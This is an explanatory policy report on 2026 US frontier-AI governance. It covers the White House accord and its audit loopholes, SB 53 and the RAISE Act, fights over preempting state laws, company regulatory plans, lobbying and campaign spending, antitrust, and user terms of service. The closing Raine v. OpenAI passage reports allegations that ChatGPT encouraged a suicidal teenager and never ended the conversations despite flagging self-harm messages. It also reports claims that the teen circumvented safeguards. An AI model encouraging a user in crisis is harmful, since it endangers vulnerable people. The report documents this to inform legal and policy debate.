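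News reports use two names for the 2026 accord. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives the title on the signed document, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. It is one page long and describes four layers of checks:

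1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
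4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and oversees the fixes.

The accord's text says what companies "should" do and sets no penalty, although webindia123 reported that it "mandates" these layers. In the firmer closing lines, the signatories wrote that it might make sense to codify the steps over time, but that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" whether or not a law required it. A legislator could read that as a sign that the companies would not fight a law, or as a reason not to pass one.

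The accord goes further than existing American law in one respect. It promises outside audits, which California's SB 53 doesn't require. But the auditor only has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. An auditor could therefore find that weak controls were working as intended. Outside certification of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar flaw.

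The auditors are another weak point. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the head of an assessment firm asks who will audit the AI auditors and calls the gap a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her question is still fair, because each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it.

Trump expected competition between the companies to help enforce the accord. He told reporters that the companies' survival would be at stake if something went wrong, and that "they're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But companies usually can't see how their rivals train or test models, and the accord gives them no right to look. Duball noticed that Trump did not list the Federal Trade Commission among the agencies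 that would deal with misuse of the models. The commission can act against companies that mislead the public, so it might bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but probably not against one that openly withdrew from the accord.

Some of the accord's defenders had little to do with the companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute post, makes a libertarian case for the accord, describing it as in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord aimed to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

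Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center found the accord's language too vague and told the same reporters that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Shortly before the signing, Wheeler had already argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, that companies' decisions about AI needed to serve the public interest.

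Even supporters of the accord disagreed about its purpose. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety, as if the job were finished. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

### An overseer, but no named auditor

Trump appointed someone to oversee the accord within days, as he had promised. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that Clayton would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its tasks include consulting consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

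The task force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

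The auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably use, and the board committees may meet on the day the standards are due. The first reviews may therefore show little more than that the paperwork exists. Stan points out that the companies have no deadline for finishing an audit. According to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, they also have not defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

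Faisal also reports that the force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, rather than with each one separately. That could help the companies agree on common standards, but it also makes their own association an intermediary between them and the overseer.

As of 6 December, none of the six companies appears to have publicly named an auditor. This was not a breach, because the deadline had not passed. The choice of auditor will matter because an evaluator with access to unreleased models could learn much more than an accounting firm that reviews documents.

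### Did the accord forestall a federal law?

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

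The accord has no equivalent of the 45 days, so a signatory could follow all four layers and still release a model before any government official had seen it.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, warned against legislating hastily, and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. The White House released the text of the accord later that day. Cruz probably knew that the executives were meeting Trump and may have expected some kind of agreement, but he did not mention the accord in the objections that Roll Call reported, and nothing he is reported to have said suggests that it changed his mind.

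House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks are better evidence that voluntary commitments forestall regulation, because he largely controls which bills reach the House floor. Outside the White House after the meeting, he promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" but did not commit to any legislation. Instead, he praised the companies' statement of principles and its layers of internal and external review. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

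When reporters asked Johnson about a law, he pointed to a pledge, as the forestalling account predicts. But he would probably have delayed legislation anyway. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Congress was nowhere near a consensus and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found the same reluctance in Washington while industry leaders were publicly asking for rules. Johnson also gave reasons unrelated to the accord. Duball reports that he told reporters technological progress had made an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

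Other members of Congress viewed self-regulation differently. Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of their share price. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release. Senator Thom Tillis, also a Republican, saw self-imposed rules as a first step that might lead to some form of certification and guide state legislatures, which is close to the building-block view.

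A better test of the accord will be the bill on catastrophic AI risks that Cruz said he was writing with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. If the senators drop a duty such as outside audits and say the accord already covers it, the accord will have weakened a specific law. If they copy its four layers and add penalties, it will have served as a draft of the law. The outcome was not known when the companies accepted their deadlines in December.

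### Laws built from companies' own practices

Legislators in California, New York and the EU have turned some voluntary practices into law. California's law was the first in the United States. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended a system of disclosure, outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. He signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

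In SB 53's findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made publishing a safety framework an industry best practice, but that some of them did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The legislature thus treated the voluntary commitments as a reason to legislate, because they showed that the duty was practical but companies had met it too unevenly for it to remain voluntary.

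New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that replaced much of the text with language from SB 53.

In the EU, independent experts wrote the code of practice with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter adopted the basic design of the companies' frameworks.

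| | Kept from companies' practices | Added | Lost along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | A safety framework that each company writes for itself; a report with each new frontier model | A duty to follow the framework; incident reports to a state office, usually within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers; fines | SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, shutdown requirement and annual outside audits |
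| **RAISE Act** | Mostly the same as SB 53 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a new office in the state's financial regulator | The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk; fines of up to $30 million, now at most $3 million |
| **EU code** | Frameworks with risk thresholds; testing before release | Reports to the AI Office; four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess; outside evaluation in many cases | Large-scale discrimination, which an early draft had listed among the main risks |

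SB 1047 is partial evidence of what California would have done if companies had never written frameworks. Majorities in both chambers voted for that bill, which was stronger than SB 53, so legislators had not concluded that disclosure was enough. SB 53 is weaker mainly because the governor vetoed SB 1047, and he gave no sign that the companies' promises were the reason. But SB 1047 also let developers write their own safety protocols, so the companies' approach had shaped even the stricter bill.

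Legislators also made concessions while writing SB 53. A version from the summer of 2025 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed a voluntary agreement, either the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California accepted only a limited version, which lets a company follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents if the state approves it.

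Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. It argued that without a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures to compete. Five months later it cited competition when it dropped its own unconditional promise to pause development. SB 53 would not have prevented that kind of change, because a company may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The law does make it riskier for a company to backslide without announcing it.

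The EU has more control over what a framework contains, because companies can't remove the code's requirements by editing their own documents. They can, however, refuse to sign the code. Meta refused, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. A company that refuses must still show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties, which began to apply to new models in August 2025. The Act gave the Commission the power to fine developers from August 2026.

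### Laws blocked by other means

Opponents of AI laws have also tried to override them or stop states from enforcing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a late compromise would have shortened it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, with Senator Thom Tillis casting the only vote to keep it.

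The moratorium's supporters mainly argued that conflicting state laws would slow American companies in the race with China. They did not rely on the companies' pledges, which had been in place for almost two years. They also offered no federal safety rules in exchange, so the many governors and state attorneys general who opposed the ban could easily attack it. An attempt to revive the ban in the annual defence bill failed that December.

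Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a proposal that Congress could pass to override state laws.

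Trump's order did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after he issued it. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026. The order may have discouraged other states. In September 2026, Duball found that state legislatures were still passing AI laws but concentrating on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. Those subjects are popular with voters regardless of the order, so the change of focus is weak evidence that the order discouraged states.

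In June 2026, days after Trump ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft offered something to both opponents of state AI laws and safety campaigners. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but would not affect laws on how people use or deploy AI.

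In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights and risks from models they use internally. Trahan's office said the draft would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, along with standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. State attorneys general could still enforce them. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation.

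The draft was stronger than state law in some ways, but it would have stopped states from going further while it was in force. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, said it would turn the current minimum for state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed its attention to catastrophic risks and loss of control, but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. A three-year limit would limit the harm from a mistake, but three years is a long time in AI, where companies have rewritten their safety frameworks several times in that period.

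Obernolte and Trahan published the text for comment before introducing it, and Congress was still deadlocked at the end of September. The frontier laws in California and New York were still law. Cruz was insisting that any federal standard also address state laws, and the Senate negotiators' draft that month also contained an override of state laws. Members of Congress who agree on safety tests may therefore still vote against each other's bills because they disagree about overriding state laws. That disagreement would cause delay even if no company had ever made a pledge.

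## What AI companies ask for in public and what they lobby for

By autumn 2026, several AI companies were saying that voluntary commitments were not enough, which is not what one would expect if they had made them only to avoid regulation. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned (Lehane, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

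A company risks little by calling for regulation if no law is likely to pass, and it can ask for a weak law to avoid a strong one. We can learn more about what companies want from the details of their proposals and from the bills and candidates that they and their investors spent money on.

### Who would test models, and who could stop a release

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June 2026. Mark Zuckerberg set out a very different approach in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. OpenAI's plan relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute.

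| | Testing | Power to block a release | Outside audits | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | The developer, with regular reviews by an independent evaluator | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | The evaluator publishes its own view of the risks | Congress overrides them only if federal law is at least as strict as Anthropic's plan |
| **OpenAI** | CAISI, once it has the capacity | None; CAISI recommends changes | A yearly check that the developer follows the rules | Congress overrides those on the same frontier risks |
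| **Google** | The developer, which attests to an industry-funded body that it followed its framework | No discretionary government power | A yearly confidential check of procedures | Federal government leads on national security |
| **Meta** | The government, using partly trained models | None; Meta opposes delays | None mentioned | No proposal |

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that evaluators see a company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and say publicly whether they disagree with the company. To stop companies from picking lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

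The blocking power is less definite than Amodei's comparison with cars, aeroplanes and drugs suggests. Anthropic offers a range of options and says policymakers could start with a lighter one. An agency would review the developer's reports and the independent evaluation. If these were missing or inadequate, or showed a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying further models. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use. But one optional safeguard would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so it could do nothing about a model it thought was dangerous if the developer and a qualified evaluator both disagreed.

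OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require federal testing of the most capable models but let the developer decide whether to release them. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its testing deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the requirement by underfunding CAISI, although OpenAI asks for the funding to come first.

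The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specifies federal preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors its proposed system would depend on. Under OpenAI's plan, state laws would stand until a comprehensive federal law replaced them, but testing under that law would start only once CAISI was ready, so states could lose their authority before the federal government had tested anything.

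Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO), modelled partly on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry would fund it, a federal agency would supervise it, and its board would have both independent directors and industry representatives. At first, auditors would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. They would work from a predefined set of documents, the company could respond to problems before the report was final, and the report would stay confidential. Google expects audits to assess safety itself once FARO has adopted standards.

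Such a system can be confidential without being weak. Nuclear peer review is also confidential, but it is backed by a regulator that can close reactors. Much of FARO's value would depend on whether the agency backing it had comparable power, and Google doesn't specify which agency that would be.

Zuckerberg proposes that companies give the government partly trained models, along with engineers who can help it protect critical systems. He objects to any policy that slows American releases "even by a month", though he accepts that taking longer may be right if American companies have a large lead. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that he doesn't mention external audits. But Meta promised them when it signed the White House accord, so its voluntary commitment went further on this point than the law Meta was advocating.

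Pielemeier and colleagues also include Microsoft. In its main statement, from 2023, Microsoft called for a regulator that would license powerful models before deployment, which is a stronger plan than OpenAI's or Google's.

### What lobbying reports can and can't show

Federal law requires companies to disclose how much they spend lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The largest technology companies spend the most. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives yearly totals of $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.10 million for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and $9.36 million for Microsoft, but these include lobbying on subjects other than AI.

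Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying, but their spending is rising faster. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, both records at the time. In the second quarter, they spent $1.97 million and $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Over the first half of the year, OpenAI's spending nearly doubled and Anthropic's nearly tripled, while Google's and Microsoft's stayed about the same, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*.

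Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter, which ended the day after the companies signed the White House accord. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* calculates that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

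Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying while asking for a stricter law, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI can't be right in telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". A company may lobby more simply because it has more at stake in Washington. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them intended to reduce harm. Lobbyists might be supporting some of these bills, opposing others or asking for amendments.

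A company's lobbying reports must list the issues and bills it lobbied on, but not whether it supported them, what changes it requested or how much it spent on each. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That list alone doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the standards to be stricter.

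Federal lobbying reports leave out lobbying of state governments, which have passed most of the binding American rules on frontier models. They also don't cover advertising or grants to think tanks, and an adviser who spends less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying generally doesn't have to register. Companies also lobby through trade associations. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their associations at $20 million for the first quarter of 2026.

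### Campaign money for and against AI rules

Election spending is better evidence of which side the donors are on. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

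The money supported two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation, gets funding from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, among others, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards, received $20 million from Anthropic. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit tied to three super PACs. Its head, the former congressman Brad Carson, denied that it was simply an Anthropic tool and told Fortune (2026) that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations.

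By June, "pro-innovation" groups had spent $22 million on 2026 elections and "pro-safety" groups nearly $28 million, according to Transformer figures reported by Fortune (2026). Leading the Future still had $31.5 million in reserve at the end of June. Both sides supported both Republicans and Democrats. Carson's network spent about $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from North Carolina, and $250,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican from Nebraska, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

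The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Groups favouring tough AI rules spent more than $18 million supporting him, including roughly $12 million from Public First Action, according to an article posted by Encode AI, an advocacy group. Bores lost the Democratic primary.

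The RAISE Act is the clearest mismatch between what a company said and what one of its leaders funded. Lehane lists it among the laws OpenAI has supported, yet OpenAI's president, Brockman, helped pay for Leading the Future's campaign to keep the act's author, Bores, out of Congress. Brockman gave the money personally, so it isn't proof of company policy. Leading the Future targeted Bores in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed a weaker version of the act, so OpenAI could have opposed the original and supported the final law. But the campaign against Bores continued for months after she signed it.

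According to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in the primaries, of whom 25 had won and one had lost, and Public First Action had won every race it entered except Bores's. These records may overstate the groups' power, because a group can easily achieve a record like this by supporting candidates who would have won anyway.

The November results were much worse for the industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the next morning in which cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had spent money. Their side lost nine, and 73% of their spending on these races went to the losing side. Her figures combine the two industries, so they don't show the results of AI spending alone. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported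 that the AI groups' biggest general-election bet lost in that state, as did most of the Republicans they backed.

Public First called this a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. That probably goes too far, because voters had many other reasons to reject a candidate, and incumbents may still avoid sponsoring an AI bill that could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thinks the money spent defending Bores undermined that kind of intimidation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs were already changing tactics before the election in response to a bipartisan backlash.

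Some of the money can't be traced. Super PACs must name their donors, but nonprofits such as Public First Action usually don't have to, and a super PAC can list such a nonprofit as its donor. A company could therefore fund candidates who oppose a law it publicly supports without voters finding out.

Campaign spending also makes it harder to show that pledges forestall laws. Donors who oppose a bill can try to unseat the legislators who support it without offering any voluntary measure. If legislators then hesitate to pass the bill, they may be responding to the spending rather than to a pledge.

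### Why a company might ask for a law

A company that sincerely wants regulation should accept duties that burden it and spend money to get them enacted. Anthropic fits this description best. It endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, funded the campaigns of candidates who support regulation, and proposed letting evaluators publish their disagreements with it.

However, some of those duties would add little to Anthropic's existing commitments. Its plan would require a risk report at least every six months, which Anthropic already promises, and a law would make its competitors do the same. Anthropic could still be sincere, since a company can believe a rule is necessary and also benefit from it. The proposed blocking power is better evidence of sincerity because it would create a new risk for Anthropic, although the optional limits would reduce that risk considerably.

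OpenAI's position became more favourable to regulation over the summer. In July, Lehane (2026) warned of "policy creep" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In September he endorsed four California bills, including one to designate organisations that could assess AI risks. He said OpenAI had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. That may be true, as the company had just judged Astra to be its first Critical model. But all four bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could only influence the governor's decision, and OpenAI would not have to defend the bills through months of amendments.

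Companies may also support a modest law to avoid a stricter one. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued this in 2023, noting that OpenAI called for regulating artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, which would exclude everything it was already selling. Her objection fits the 2026 plans less well, because Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations would cover models that large developers already sell, and OpenAI would require federal testing of its most capable products.

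OpenAI's plan would go beyond California's SB 53 by requiring federal tests and yearly audits. But CAISI could only recommend changes, whereas the board in Senator Warner's bill could set enforceable technical standards. The plan would be an improvement if Congress would otherwise pass nothing, but it could lead to a weaker law if Congress would otherwise pass something like Warner's bill. The proposed override of state laws is the best evidence for this explanation, because it would take away powers that states have now in exchange for a federal system that doesn't yet exist.

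Lehane also wrote that industry standards would "complement—not replace—mandatory federal safeguards". Outsiders can test this statement against OpenAI's later lobbying. If the company tells senators that they can drop a duty because the White House accord covers it, it will be contradicting its stated policy.

Rules can also protect large companies from smaller ones. Cohere, a Canadian developer, publicly objected to the leading companies' influence over AI rules, and Pielemeier and colleagues list it among the competitors opposing that influence. Cohere has its own interest here, since its safety framework came last in SaferAI's comparison.

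Most of the plans' thresholds don't support the simplest version of this complaint. Anthropic's plan would cover only developers that exceed the computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Lehane wants to exempt startups and small developers. Google's plan is less protective of small companies. FARO's initial test could be 10²⁶ computing operations with no minimum revenue, so a small company that trained one very large model would have to join.

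Smaller companies have a stronger objection to who would write the standards. FARO could draw on guidelines from the developers' Frontier Model Forum, and industry representatives would sit on its board. Exempt companies might still have to meet those standards if customers or insurers began to expect them. Some proposals would also benefit the leading companies commercially. Anthropic wants official channels for reporting distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Stopping this could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading and protect Anthropic's products from cheaper competitors.

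These explanations don't apply to Meta, which isn't asking for a strict law. It opposes policies that would delay releases, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* cites a report that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI.

### Influence over what counts as a problem

An industry can influence regulation without defeating any bill. *Regulatory capture* is when an industry steers rules or regulators towards its own interests at the public's expense. In a 2024 RAND study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how this might happen in the United States.

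The experts interviewed worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. These counts show what informed people were concerned about, but not how much influence each method had. Lobbying totals would capture little of this activity beyond direct advocacy.

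Google's plan treats frontier models as a special danger and leaves more widely used AI largely to existing law, which a critique published by Tech Policy Press describes as agenda-setting. Google also wants Congress to require watermarks on AI-generated content and protections for children who use chatbots, so it supports some new rules for everyday AI. But the plan makes the most dangerous future models the main reason for a new regulator, and companies would be in a strong position to advise that regulator because they know the most about such models.

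Voluntary commitments can set the agenda in the same way. The companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks, and California and New York kept that focus when they turned the frameworks into law. Legislators had good reasons to worry about catastrophes, but it is hard to know whether they would have done more about discrimination or job losses if the companies' first commitments had covered those issues.

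### Private papers on policy

Lawsuits have made public very few internal documents about why AI companies support or oppose regulation. The best known are emails from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that their proposed laboratory would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". A month later he suggested waiting until the laboratory was under way to release a public letter about regulation.

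These emails are consistent with an early and genuine interest in regulation. But Altman had a reason to sound cautious, because he was trying to recruit Musk, who was already worried about AI. The emails also don't show what OpenAI wanted after it had products to sell.

*Time* magazine used freedom of information requests to obtain a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3, should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. By the following spring, Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation. A company can want regulation and still object to a particular category, so the paper doesn't contradict that call. But it shows that OpenAI was privately asking for narrower duties on its existing products shortly before it became known for inviting regulation, which supports West's argument.

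OpenAI has also used its lawsuit with Musk to seek documents from others. In 2025 it subpoenaed Encode for, among other things, messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Nothing comparable to the tobacco archives has appeared for AI, and the documents released so far don't reveal whether anyone at these companies proposed a safety commitment as a way to stop a law.

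### What competitors may promise one another

AI companies also argue that they can't go much further voluntarily, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, which could include an agreement to delay better products. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

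In June 2026 OpenAI asked policymakers for "legal certainty" so that developers could share information about threats, incidents and testing methods. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

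The subscribers will have to show that the companies agreed with one another, because executives can independently conclude that AI is moving too fast. Even a weak case could discourage safety discussions, because lawyers may advise executives to avoid them. Most antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may exchange safety tests, without allowing them to coordinate release dates or prices.

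The antitrust argument is reasonable for a joint pause, but it doesn't excuse weak promises that a company makes on its own. No antitrust rule stops OpenAI from letting an outside evaluator veto its releases, or Google from publishing its audit reports. Competitors can also generally join in asking Congress to slow them all down, because courts protect joint lobbying even for laws that would reduce competition. Companies that believe a slowdown is necessary but fear a lawsuit can therefore support a bill that makes the slowdown mandatory.

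If the subscribers' case reaches discovery, the companies may also have to hand over records of what their leaders said privately about slowing down.

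## AI users made responsible by warnings, terms of use and court defences

AI companies can impose duties on their users by contract, without needing legislators to change the law. Anyone who opens a chatbot account accepts a contract that the company wrote, and the company can cite it in court if something goes wrong. OpenAI and xAI have both done so.

### What companies ask of users

OpenAI's best-known request to users appears under its chatbot's answers: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Anthropic and Google show similar lines. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate an answer's accuracy before they use or share it. They also set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be at least 18.

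xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, now trades as SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) bind users to an acceptable-use policy, send most disputes to courts in two Texas counties, and ask users to give up class actions where the law allows. The last two clauses have nothing to do with using Grok safely, and mainly make the company harder to sue. SpaceXSI also lets children join at 13.

OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, in which case OpenAI notifies the parent.

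Companies also pay for AI literacy. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic joined an American teachers' union in a $23 million programme to train 400,000 teachers over five years. Pupils could benefit whatever the companies' motives, just as Keep America Beautiful's volunteers did pick up litter.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims. Their complaint called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They allege that OpenAI designed the model to encourage emotional dependence and cut short its safety testing. They also say that OpenAI's systems identified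 377 messages as self-harm content (Fortune, 2025) and that the company never ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. Its filing, quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". OpenAI noted that its terms forbid seeking advice about self-harm and warn against relying on output "as a sole source of truth". It also cited its ban on bypassing safeguards and a help page advising users to verify answers, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide*.

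The advice to verify answers has little to do with this case. Raine's parents say ChatGPT encouraged him while he was in crisis, not that it got a fact wrong. He could not have protected himself from such encouragement by checking facts.

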